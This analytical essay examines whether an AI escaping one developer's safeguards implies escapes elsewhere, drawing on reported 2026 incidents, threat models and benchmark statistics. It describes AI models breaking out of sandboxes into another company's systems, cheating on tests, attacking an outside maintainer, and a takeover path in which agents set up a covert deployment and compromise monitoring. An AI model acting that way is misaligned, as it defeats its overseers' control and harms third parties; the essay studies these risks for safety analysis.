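# Would an AI that escapes one organization soon escape everywhere?

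## What the argument says and what counts as escape

Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can regain it only at extreme cost, or not at all. Gruetzemacher (2026) builds an emergency response plan on this definition in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*. Under this definition, humanity as a whole either has control or lacks it. But several companies develop advanced AI systems, each with its own machines, staff and security, and a serious failure could well begin at just one of them. According to one argument, the failure could not stay there.

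An AI system that defeats one developer's safeguards does so by finding weaknesses in computer systems and in the people who monitor them. That skill is general, so the same system, or another equally capable one, could defeat every other developer's safeguards too. A loss of control at one firm will therefore lead to a loss of control everywhere.

If a local loss of control can stay local, other developers and governments have time to study what went wrong, repair the same weakness in their own systems, and perhaps use the AI systems they still control against the one they don't. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses a related hopeful idea, the "strategy stealing assumption" of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. It holds that if people solve alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend), the aligned systems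 can fight for control just as hard as a rogue one. It is far from certain that people will solve alignment. If a local loss of control is only a stage in a wider one, there may be no time for any of these responses, and protections for other developers have to be in place beforehand.

The argument also relies on the unstated premise that the AI would spread to other organizations before the firm that lost control of it could find it and shut it down. Whether that would happen depends on more than the AI's skill.

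An escape is any case in which an AI system acts outside the limits its operator set, against the operator's intent. The operator is whoever runs the system, whether its developer or a customer. Safeguards are everything the operator uses to keep the system within those limits: isolation, access rights, monitoring, and the staff who respond to alerts. A sandbox is one such safeguard. It is a closed computing environment in which the operator runs or tests a system, and it should have no unapproved contact with other systems. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) distinguishes sandboxing from airgapping, which severs all outside connections. A sandbox may keep an approved channel open, for instance to fetch software packages. A lapse is a specific mistake or omission by an organization that made an escape possible or easier, such as leaving a connection open or failing to act on an alert.

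Escape in this sense requires much less than loss of control. A system that contacts one forbidden website has escaped, even if the operator stops it a minute later. In the *Loss of Control Playbook* from Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) offer a scale that helps show how far apart the two are. They place 12 scenarios from the literature along two axes: severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They use economic impact as a rough proxy for both. The lowest level, "deviation", covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but are relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage or suffering and is difficult to contain, though still possible, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction. Stix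 and colleagues warn that the boundaries between these levels are not exact.

"Bounded" here means that containment remains possible, regardless of how many firms are involved. Minor escapes at every developer on the same afternoon would count as deviation if everyone stopped them by evening. A single escape from one firm would be strict if it led to extinction. Gruetzemacher similarly argues that an incident may occur in one country, but the system's entrenchment is a global matter.

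### Degrees of escape

Press accounts use "escaped" and "broke out" for events that differ greatly in how hard they are to undo. The mildest is reach, in which a system in a sandbox makes contact with machines outside it but keeps running on its operator's hardware and stops when the operator stops it. The best-known case of 2026 involved at least reach. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), models under test in July got from a sandbox onto the public internet and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Reaching another company's servers is serious, but it is different from continuing to run after OpenAI has cut the model off, and it is not evidence that the model was copied elsewhere.

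A lasting foothold is harder to undo, because something survives the end of the run. It might be a working password, a hidden account, a program on somebody else's machine, or an unapproved deployment of the system inside the company that built it. Stopping the original job no longer fixes the problem, because somebody also has to find the foothold and make sure there are no others.

Another kind of escape is copying out the weights, the numbers that training produces and that define the model. With a copy of the weights and suitable hardware, the model can run where its developer cannot shut it down. This still does not make the AI independent, since a file of weights does nothing until someone or something runs it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separately lists the further ability to create or maintain copies or variants of oneself in various circumstances, which it calls "autonomous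 replication and adaptation". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) summarizes how Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks that ability might play out, with agents earning money, buying their own computing power and spreading across networks. Ball is warning about a possibility, not describing the July incident.

The location of a model's weights may not settle whether it has escaped. *But have the weights left the server*, a LessWrong discussion of the July incident, includes the worry that a model might already hold some point of control outside the company, "weights or no". It also includes the suggestion that rogue systems at large might resemble the computer viruses of the 1980s, damaging but well short of a takeover, because they could not improve themselves faster than the AI systems in the labs. If so, a model could escape completely from one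 developer without any other developer's systems escaping.

### Meanings of "everywhere"

"It would soon escape everywhere" can mean that the same system escapes at every organization that runs it, that the escaped system breaks into other organizations, or that equally capable systems escape at other developers. People confuse these meanings without noticing, and a hypothetical case shows how much they differ.

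Suppose a developer called Alder trains a model named Heron, and two hospitals run Heron on their own machines. A rival developer, Birch, has its own equally capable model, Wren.

- Heron gets out at Alder and at both hospitals, because all three bought the same faulty sandbox. It never breaks into any other organization, and Wren stays put.
- Heron gets out at Alder alone, then breaks into Birch and reads its files. The hospitals' copies of Heron remain within their limits, and so does Wren.
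- Heron gets out at Alder and Wren gets out at Birch in the same month. Each rents a server and breaks into nobody, and the hospitals' copies of Heron never leave their sandboxes.

In each story, one of the meanings is true and the other two are false. The three also have different causes, so evidence for one may provide little support for another.

When many organizations run the same model, the danger is that the copies share its faults. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that shared models and common dependencies can produce correlated errors across deployments, and that whether the errors stay local depends on how the deployments interact and which safeguards still work. *AI might surprise itself by going rogue* suggests that an AI may have a latent potential to grab power that only the right opportunity reveals, and that a news event known to most copies could trigger it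 in many of them at once. This concerns whether the copies would try to escape more than whether they could. Decent sandboxes could still contain them even if they all turned against their operators at the same time.

The break-in story is closest to the wording of the argument, in which one AI defeats everyone's safeguards. But it involves two different tasks. Heron got out of Alder's sandbox from the inside, using whatever tools and access Alder had supplied, and it would have to get into Birch from the outside, without them. Getting in also wouldn't amount to a loss of control at Birch, because Wren would still be as obedient as before even if Heron could read Birch's files.

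How soon equally able systems at other developers might escape depends partly on how far behind those developers are. If Birch is a year behind Alder, then Alder's escape is weak evidence about Birch's safeguards until the year is up, and Birch may have used that time to repair them. *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* reports that this kind of lead shapes how researchers think about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Most of the researchers consulted for the paper were much less concerned about those models because they expected the strongest closed models to stay far enough ahead that any loss of control would show up first inside a lab. On that view, the labs' lead also gives everyone else a warning period of unknown length.

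### Where the argument comes from

No known published text states the whole argument. The three-sentence version is a reconstruction from claims that people have made separately, mostly for other purposes.

The idea that AI failures might happen together comes mostly from *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019). Christiano supposes that training will produce some systems that seek influence, and that these will behave well as long as good behavior is the best way to gain it. In this scenario, companies, police forces and armies come to depend on them. Then a shock such as a war or a serious cyberattack causes a few systems to fail. Their failures make the shock larger, more systems face conditions unlike their training and fail too, and frightened people start to fail as well. Christiano's point of no return is the moment when "we could not recover from a correlated automation failure".

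In this scenario, AI systems are already at work all over society with their owners' approval, so none of them has to break out of a developer's sandbox. The failure spreads through shared incentives and shared dependence, and doesn't require one system skilled enough to beat every defense. But Christiano also writes that if people are good at stopping small failures, they "may not get any medium-sized warning shots at all". This helps the argument, because a long loss of control at one firm would be a medium-sized warning shot.

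Later work applied the idea of correlation to safeguards. Developers commonly plan to stack several safety techniques so that one catches what another misses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that if the failures of ten techniques correlate perfectly, using all ten gives no more protection than using one. This point concerns the safeguards around a single system, whereas the argument depends on different companies' safeguards failing together, which needs separate evidence.

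Other writers emphasize ability. Yampolskiy (2020) makes the most sweeping claim, in *On Controllability of AI*, that powerful AI systems are uncontainable. If he is right, no firm's barriers would hold, so nobody would need to infer from an escape at one firm that others are vulnerable. He cites a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues, but it supports a narrower claim. The proof supposes a procedure that can tell, for every possible program and input, whether running the program will harm humans. Such a procedure could be used to tell whether any given program ever halts. Turing proved that no procedure can do that in general, so the harm-checking procedure cannot exist either. As Yampolskiy acknowledges, this rules out only a procedure that works for arbitrary programs. A developer guarding one model on one network has a far smaller problem, which may or may not be solvable.

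In *Can we just pull the plug?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares complain that AI companies explain away each warning sign. As long as that continues, they say, all an AI needs in order to escape is to become more capable than the companies have prepared for. They suggest it might then run in a rogue state's data center, for example, or as smaller copies on stolen computers. They don't argue that an escape from one company implies escapes from the rest, probably because they think one escaped superintelligence would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

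Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, helped investigate the July incident and in August 2026 described a path to takeover that runs through a single company. Agents first set up a covert deployment inside the AI developer. They bring newer and more capable models into it and compromise the monitoring that could expose it. As the company hands over more of its work to AI, the covert group comes to control the company's operations and the development of its future models. By then governments and militaries may depend completely on those models, which would let the group seize hard power. Cotra thought leading systems would likely be capable of the first step within six months, and she called the rest plausible. Her path is nearly the reverse of the argument, since the danger comes from the loss of control staying unnoticed inside one firm for a long time.

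Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, a 2026 essay first published in Foreign Policy, comes closest to the argument's conclusion. It starts from the escape at OpenAI and generalizes to everyone, declaring in its subtitle that "attempts at control are futile" and that policy should turn to defense. Axios quotes a more careful general statement from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to go on responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer. That may well be true, but the labs could still be weak in different places, so that what works against one fails against another.

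### Three replies

One reply is that AI ability is uneven, so a system may excel at one part of an escape and fail at the next. Robert Wiblin reports that David Rein, who tested for such weaknesses from inside Anthropic, agreed that models could run small rogue deployments there but found the models "comically bad" at some parts of the process.

Another is that some organizations are better defended than others, in which case an escape from the weakest shows little about the strongest.

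Finally, an escape may owe more to one firm's lapse than to the AI's ability. Two experts who spoke to Scientific American about the July incident leaned toward this view. Casper said the test appeared "not particularly well sandboxed", and Saxe said OpenAI should probably have air-gapped it, though he admitted that he did not know the details of the setup.

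## The reasoning step by step, and what one escape can prove

The three replies are objections to different steps of the argument, but the short version doesn't separate those steps. The full version needs five premises.

1. The system got out through ability, not because a barrier was missing.
2. That ability also works against other kinds of safeguards.
3. Other organizations' safeguards are not much stronger.
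4. The system, or an equally able one, gets the chance to escape elsewhere and tries.
5. AI ability grows faster than the other organizations can strengthen their defenses.

If the first four held for every organization today, nobody would need the fifth. It is there for the organizations whose safeguards still hold.

### Ability or a missing barrier

After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, people immediately disagreed about premise 1. Nate Soares called the event a warning shot against making models smarter, according to WTOP's *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026). Others in the article thought the outcome unsurprising because OpenAI's staff had chosen to turn off some safeguards for the test. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the word "rogue" in a post included in Common Dreams' *Calls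 for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. She wrote that the AI was doing a task "it was directed and given access to do".

Olson, by contrast, argues in *OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face shows AI is getting too hard* that sandboxes in general are becoming less reliable, because they have bugs like any other software and the models inside are getting better at finding them. This argument generalizes from one firm's sandbox to everyone's, so it relies on premise 2. Olson supports the generalization with cases from other firms' coding tools, but in those cases the AI manipulated trusted software outside the sandbox and did not break the sandbox itself.

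Explaining an escape by either ability or a missing barrier alone is also too simple. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of 487 recorded events, treats the failures of AI agents as failures of a whole system, in which a model's behavior combines with passwords, tools and the authority that people have delegated to it. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, expresses this idea as a formula. The chance that an agent escapes on a given occasion is *a* × *b*, where *a* is the chance that it attempts something outside its limits and *b* is the chance that the boundary fails to stop the attempt.

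Suppose one agent tries to escape half the time, against a boundary that stops 98% of attempts. Another tries 2% of the time, against a boundary that stops half. Both escape 1% of the time, but the first is much more worrying for a neighbor with an ordinary boundary. An agent's ability mostly affects *b*, because a skilled agent picks attempts that are more likely to work. Bouke therefore warns against treating *b* as a property of the environment alone.

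Bouke also went through 22 incident reports from January 2025 to September 2026 and found that in 20 of them the environment let something through. This is weaker evidence against premise 1 than it seems, because people write incident reports after something has worked, and the reports don't count the attempts that the boundary stopped. A boundary that let one attempt through would be among the 20 whether it had stopped ten thousand others or none.

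### Able and willing

Premise 4 requires an opportunity and an attempt, and neither follows from skill. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) distinguishes a system's ability to undermine control from its propensity to do so, and treats measuring each as a separate task in assessing loss of control. Propensity here means how often and why the system uses that ability against its developers' wishes.

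Some willingness to break rules seems to be common among AI models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that every model it tested on cybersecurity tasks sometimes tried to cheat, which AISI defined as taking an action that was out of scope or explicitly prohibited. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives the rates as 12.6% of test runs for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. At a rate of 8%, a developer that makes thousands of test runs should expect hundreds of attempts.

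Equally able systems are probably not far away either. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed models from many developers on one scale of capability. The ten best were within about 0.2 units of each other, while the best score was rising by about 0.55 units a year. The paper concluded that several leading labs were within a year of each other, and more likely within a few months. Those figures are from late 2025 and the order has changed since, but a lead of months would make it hard to argue that only one company will ever have a system that can escape.

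### What each meaning of "everywhere" needs

The hypothetical developers Alder and Birch, with their models Heron and Wren, show how much the premises matter to each version of the conclusion.

The easiest conclusion to establish is that Heron will escape at every organization that runs it. If Alder and the two hospitals bought the same faulty sandbox, then premise 1 can be false and premise 2 is unnecessary, since no special ability is involved and there is only one kind of safeguard to beat. The hospitals' copies must still try to escape, and the hospitals must not have fixed the fault. If the hospitals use their own safeguards, the argument needs premises 1, 2 and 3 again. Premise 5 matters only for a hospital whose safeguards hold at first.

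For Heron to break into Birch, its skill at getting out must carry over to getting in, which is a demanding version of premise 2. Premise 3 then concerns Birch's outer defenses, not its sandbox. Most of the difficulty is in premise 4, which requires Heron to keep running after Alder notices, or to do its work before then. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes an agent that escapes its developer and then gathers computing power, money and labor outside. In its scenario, several external copies are already running by the time researchers try to isolate the system. Without external copies or something similar, Alder can stop Heron by switching it off.

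Wren's escape at Birch doesn't depend on what happens to Heron. Birch runs Wren anyway, so Wren already has the opportunity and only has to be able and inclined to use it. But the argument here usually needs all five premises, especially premise 5, because Birch can use any lag between the two models to repair its safeguards.

### A threshold model

In the simplest model of the argument, every AI system has one number for its ability, *A*, and every organization has one number for the strength of its safeguards, *S*. A system escapes an organization whenever its *A* is greater than that organization's *S*.

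It follows that a system that beats one organization's safeguards also beats all weaker ones. An escape from the best-defended organization would therefore show that the system could escape from any of them, while an escape from the worst-defended one would not show whether it could escape from any other. Premise 3 means that the values of *S* lie close together, and premise 5 means that *A* rises faster than they do. A missing barrier is a safeguard with *S* near zero, which any system's *A* exceeds. Premise 2 is true by construction, because the model uses a single number for ability, so a system can't be good against one kind of safeguard and bad against another. The model also assumes that every system tries to escape.

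Real test results rarely show such a sharp line. Researchers who compare AI systems usually let success become gradually likelier as ability rises past difficulty. *Messier* (2026), a collection of agents' results from many benchmarks, uses a standard curve of this kind, the Rasch model. With safeguards in place of benchmark tasks, it becomes

P(escape) = 1 / (1 + e^(*S* − *A*))

where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The chance of escape is 50% when ability equals the strength of the safeguard, about 88% when ability is two units higher and about 12% when it is two units lower. Ho and colleagues use nearly the same curve for whole benchmarks, with an additional number for how steeply success rises, and *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) includes such a number too. On the gradual version, an escape no longer proves that *A* is greater than *S*. The system may have been weaker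 than the safeguard and lucky.

A single number for ability is a simplification. Ho and colleagues fitted their curve to 179 models and 38 benchmarks by assuming that one number can cleanly capture a model's capabilities, which they write is "of course not the case". They made this assumption because it was the simplest thing to try, and it predicted most scores fairly well.

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) models several abilities instead. It includes a setting for how far strong abilities can make up for weak ones, and at one extreme "the weakest ability is the bottleneck". An escape that takes several different steps is probably closer to that extreme. A system that is very good at finding software flaws but bad at avoiding alerts could escape from a firm where nobody watches the alerts, while a firm that watches them closely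 would catch it, even though the system's average ability is the same in both places.

### The first escape comes from the weakest safeguard

Even if the threshold model is exactly right, the first escape is weak evidence that the rest will soon follow. Suppose one system faces five organizations, and the strength of each one's safeguards is a random number from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. On average, the five values divide the scale into six equal parts, so the weakest safeguard averages about 17 and the strongest about 83. If the system's ability rises slowly from zero, the first escape comes at around 17, and its ability must rise by about another 67 points before it can escape the best-defended organization.

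The first organization to let an AI escape fails first because its containment is the weakest. Because of this selection effect, its failure is weak evidence about whether an AI could escape the organizations with the strongest containment.

The chance that the system can escape everywhere also depends on how people learn of one escape. Suppose the system's ability, like each of the five safeguards, is a random number from 0 to 100. Ability is then equally likely to take any rank among the six numbers, so before any news, the chance that the system can beat all five safeguards is one in six, or about 17%. If people then hear that it has escaped somewhere, they can rule out only the lowest rank, and the chance rises to one in five. If somebody had instead named one organization in advance and the system then escaped from that one, the chance would be one in three.

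News reports are like the first case, because companies and journalists report an escape wherever it happens, while a planned test at an organization chosen beforehand is like the second. The same escape is better evidence if someone chose the organization before it happened.

The research group FAR.AI, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, argues that frontier AI is only as safe as its weakest model. The claim is about safeguards against misuse, where it makes sense because a person who wants help with a weapon can go to whichever developer refuses least. But a claim about escape *everywhere* depends on the strongest organization, because it is false if even one organization prevents escape.

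The selection effect is limited, though, because the calculation supposes that one system faces all five organizations, whereas developers mostly test their own systems. The first escape then happens where ability exceeds the safeguards by the largest amount, which need not be where the safeguards are weakest. For example, Alder's safeguards might be at 80 and its system, Heron, at 85, while Birch's safeguards are at 40 and its system, Wren, is at 35. Alder would have the first escape despite having twice the protection. Heron would easily beat Birch's safeguards if Birch ran it, but Wren stays contained until it gains more than five points or Birch gets careless.

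This could well happen, since the company with the most capable model has the hardest system to contain, however much it spends on security. People can't tell whether an escape was just the failure of a badly defended firm until they know how capable the system was.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule can be used to work out how much one escape should change people's minds about the next organization. As Downey explains in *Absence of Evidence*, an observation is evidence for a hypothesis if it would be more likely under that hypothesis than under the alternative. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in favor of the hypothesis by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of the observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its chance if the alternative is true.

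The numbers in this example are made up for illustration. Suppose an AI system is either "strong" or "ordinary", and call a safeguard "sound" if it is in place and works as its designers intended. A strong system beats any sound safeguard 90% of the time, and an ordinary system does so 5% of the time. Before any escape, the chance that the system is strong is 10%.

Suppose 1,000 such systems, 100 strong and 900 ordinary, each face a sound safeguard. About 90 of the strong ones and 45 of the ordinary ones escape, which is 135 in all, or 13.5%. Two in three of those 135 are strong, so after one escape the probability that a system is strong rises from 10% to 67%. When the 135 face a second organization's sound safeguard, about 81 of the strong ones and two of the ordinary ones escape again. The chance of a second escape is therefore about 62%, more than four times the chance of the first.

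Now suppose that the first organization had left an easy way out, such as a network connection that its staff forgot to close. A strong system escapes through it 95% of the time and an ordinary one 90%, so 95 strong systems and 810 ordinary ones get out. Only 10.5% of the escaped systems are strong, hardly more than the 10% among all the systems, and an escaped system has about a 14% chance of beating the next sound safeguard.

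| What happens first | Chance that the system is strong | Chance that it beats the next sound safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | 13.5% |
| It escapes from a sound safeguard | 67% | 62% |
| It leaves through an open door | 10.5% | 14% |
| It fails to escape from a sound safeguard | 1% | 6% |

In the last row, a sound safeguard holds, which rarely makes the news. This is also evidence, and it should make the other organizations somewhat less worried.

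The two escapes might look the same from outside, since in both an AI that should have been in a sandbox is on the open internet. But the likelihood ratio is 18 for the sound safeguard (90% against 5%) and about 1.06 for the open door (95% against 90%). So an escape is evidence of danger elsewhere only to the extent that a weaker system would have failed to escape the same way.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives the same principle for red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output from a model. An attack that succeeds 90% of the time against both unsafe and safe models doesn't help the tester tell which kind they have. If an attack succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe models and 10% against safe ones, a single trial changes the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine.

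The most direct test of whether a weaker system would have failed is to put one in the same position. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues did something close to this at AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), after Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an attack on an outside software maintainer during a test. They took a summary of the model's work from just before it submitted malicious code, edited it in various ways, and had seven models continue from there in a simulation. Six of the seven, including the older GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, frequently continued the attack. The newer Opus 5.5 never did, although Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it suspected that its alignment was being tested.

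Willingness to attack was therefore not limited to the strongest systems, which supports premise 4. The experiment doesn't settle premise 1, because the older models started from Mythos 5's groundwork and a simulator generated the responses to everything they did. It doesn't show whether they could have got that far on their own.

### How far to trust the numbers

The example favors the argument by assuming that a strong system beats *any* sound safeguard 90% of the time, which builds in premises 2 and 3. It also assumes that the system will certainly get a chance to escape from the next organization and will try. The 62% figure for one good escape depends on all of these assumptions.

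The result also depends heavily on the inputs. If only 1% of systems are strong, the chance of beating the next sound safeguard after one escape is 18%, not 62%. If half are strong, it is 86%. The result depends just as much on how often ordinary systems beat sound safeguards. If they do so 30% of the time, one escape raises the chance of the next only from 36% to 45%, and there was already good reason to worry before the escape.

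Many attempts can also weaken the evidence. Suppose an ordinary system gets 50 independent attempts at a sound safeguard, with a 5% chance each time. It has a 92% chance of getting out at least once, and a strong system is practically certain to. People who hear only that an escape happened would then put the chance of escape from the next organization at about 14%, the same as with the open door. If they also heard about 49 failures, they could conclude that the system was almost certainly ordinary, since a strong one would have got out about 45 times. This is one reason it matters that incident reports leave out failed attempts.

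However, attempts by copies of one model in one sandbox are unlikely to be independent. Bouke shows that without independence, the chance of at least one escape can range from the chance for a single run to that chance times the number of runs, capped at 100%. For 50 runs with a 5% chance each, the range is 5% to 100%.

Nobody can yet replace the illustrative figures with measured ones. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) compares the early public record of the Hugging Face break-in with Anthropic's account of its own incidents, which were found in six of 141,006 test runs. It concludes that the two together can't be used to estimate the probability of an escape or to compare how safe the models are. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews the wider research and finds only weak evidence that current models have the properties needed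 for loss of control. It attributes this to the immaturity of the tests and explicitly does not infer that the risk is low.

The method also faces more basic objections. Integrated Inferences' *Justifying Models* points out that people often set the prior and the two likelihoods separately, although there is no good reason to expect them to be independent. Here, someone who thinks sandboxes are generally flimsy should raise the 5% for ordinary systems and perhaps also the share of systems that count as strong. *Material Induction* (2021) goes further and argues that probability does not fit every case of reasoning from evidence, so each use of it needs to be justified.

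In defense of the exercise, Bennett (2022) reports in *A Seminal Achievement* the political scientist Macartan Humphreys's remark that Bayesian analysis makes transparent the judgments people have to make anyway when they draw conclusions from case studies. That seems right here. Anyone who treats one escape as proof of the next has already assumed that a weaker system would have failed, and it is better to state that assumption so that others can dispute it.

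### Would a strong system not use the open door too?

A defender of the argument can reply that an escape through a security lapse does not show that the system was weak. A strong system would also use the lapse, because it would have no reason to break through working defenses when there was an easier way out.

In the example, this is correct. The chance that the system is strong rises slightly after it uses the door, from 10% to 10.5%. Anyone who concludes from a lapse that the AI was harmless is mistaken.

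But for the argument to work, the escape must be a reason to expect others, and the reply shows only that it is no reason for relief. Suppose someone thought beforehand that the system was as likely to be strong as not. For them, the escape raises the chance that the system would get past the next sound safeguard by about one percentage point, from 47.5% to about 48.6%. They may be right to worry, but mainly because of whatever led them to 50% in the first place, perhaps the system's results in controlled tests.

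The reply also assumes that strong systems use open doors about as often as ordinary ones do. Some strong systems might instead break through a sound safeguard before they found the door. If half of the strong systems that escape do so this way, only 47.5% of strong systems use the door, compared with 90% of ordinary ones. The chance that a system seen using the door is strong then drops to about 5.5%, and the chance that it gets past the next sound safeguard drops to about 10%. In that case, a lapse would be mild evidence of weakness after all.

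The system's actions after it escapes may be better evidence than how it got out. If it leaves through a forgotten connection and then breaks into a well-defended server, the break-in is a success against a sound safeguard and deserves the higher likelihood ratio. Finding that a lapse let OpenAI's models out in July 2026 would therefore not settle how much skill they needed for what they did next.

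A better version of the reply is about the organizations rather than the AI. If one well-funded company left a security gap, others may have done so too. Suppose it is equally likely that such gaps are common, existing at half of all organizations, or rare, existing at 5% of them. The chance that any given organization has a gap is then 27.5%. If an inspector chooses an organization in advance and finds a gap there, the chance that the next organization has one rises to about 46%.

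An ordinary system could escape from many places in such a world, so the conclusion would follow without premises 1 and 2. The danger would be greater still if the organizations' lapses shared a source, such as one supplier's faulty software (a common-cause failure). But a forgotten connection is much easier to fix than a sandbox that a strong system can beat, and news of one gives every other organization a reason to check for the same mistake.

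## Benchmark statistics on whether AI ability is general or uneven

The threshold model makes premise 2 true by giving each AI system a single number for its ability. Researchers can check how well one number describes real systems by running many of them on many benchmarks (standard sets of scored tasks) and seeing which benchmark scores rise and fall together.

Researchers usually use factor analysis to measure how general ability is. If 100 models take tests in mathematics, programming and reading, and those that do well in one subject also do well in the others, a single hidden score per model, called a factor, accounts for most of the differences between them. If scores in one subject don't predict scores in the others, each subject needs its own factor. Principal component analysis, a similar method, finds the weighted sum of the test scores that captures as much of the differences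 between models as possible. With either method, researchers report the share of the variance (the differences between models) that the largest factor accounts for. With four tests, this share would range from about 25% if the tests had nothing in common to 100% if they measured exactly the same thing.

### Studies of many models on many tests

In an early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) compared 29 language models on 27 tasks. Three factors accounted for 82% of the variance in scores: comprehension, reasoning, and language modeling, which means predicting the next piece of text. The statistical fit was poor, as the researchers had expected with so few models. The factors also overlapped, with a correlation of 0.51 between comprehension and reasoning, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

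Larger samples pointed to a single dominant factor. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) analyzed 591 models on 12 tests and found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in human intelligence testing. They had planned a statistical model with four narrower abilities under the general one, but it did not produce an interpretable result. They acknowledge that their tests were rather similar, with none on spatial ability, and that this may have inflated the figure. Noise can lower the figure by weakening the correlations between tests. The lowest correlation, 0.35, was between two short tests that both used elementary mathematics questions, which seem unlikely to need very different abilities.

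In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) found that one component captured nearly 80% of the variance among 77 models on eight benchmarks. They also used simple benchmarks to predict how well GPT-4 would do on agent tasks, which take many steps. This is closer to the evidence required for premise 2, because ability at one kind of task predicted success at a quite different kind. But the prediction also required weaker models' results on the same agent tasks, and there are usually no such results for another company's sandbox.

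The research organization Epoch AI maintains a single score for AI models, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which it computes from 41 benchmarks and scales so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The index developed from a curve that Ho and colleagues fitted to 1,324 benchmark scores. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, a single number per model accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores. This was a lenient check because they had fitted the curve to those same scores. The errors also varied by model family. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and several did worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite.

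A stricter check is to hide one benchmark and predict its scores from the rest. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) did this with benchmarks that imitate paid work, including command-line tasks. A model's average on the other eleven benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in the hidden one. Using three factors instead of one average raised this slightly, to 81%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also reports a single dominant factor, but it took its scores from the same public leaderboard as Zhu, so the two results are not really independent.

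| Study | Models | Tests | Share for the largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | nearly 80% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |

These shares are only roughly comparable, because the methods differ and each study could use only the tests for which it had scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds a share of only about half in the data behind Epoch's own index, perhaps because its benchmarks are more varied. The number of factors is even less settled. Zhu cites a study by Maimon and colleagues that found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to sets of tests that don't cover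 enough of the relevant abilities.

### How much of the factor is progress over time

Part of the general factor comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises all the correlations. Despite these high correlations, models released in the same year might differ greatly in which tasks they do well.

When Zhu removed the part of each score that the model's release date predicts, the largest factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this change is wide, from a rise of about 5 points to a fall of about 33. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, made a similar adjustment for 19 models on five benchmarks, and the share fell from 90% to 77%, so one factor remained dominant in both studies.

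The right figure to use depends on the version of the argument. If the worry is that next year's systems will beat today's safeguards, the time trend is part of the worry and there is no reason to remove it. If Heron has just escaped from Alder and people want to know whether Wren, released the same month, has the same skills, the figure adjusted for the time trend is the better guide.

### One ability or many trained together

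A strong general factor has at least two possible explanations, which Epoch AI's post calls "deep" and "contingent", and benchmark scores would look much the same under either. In the deep case, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves the model at all of them. In the contingent case, developers have to improve each ability separately, but they work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do everything.

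This difference matters a lot for premise 2. In a deep world, a system that became good at escaping one sandbox could probably escape an unfamiliar one too. In a contingent world, its skill would extend about as far as its training had, so a safeguard unlike anything in its training could stop it.

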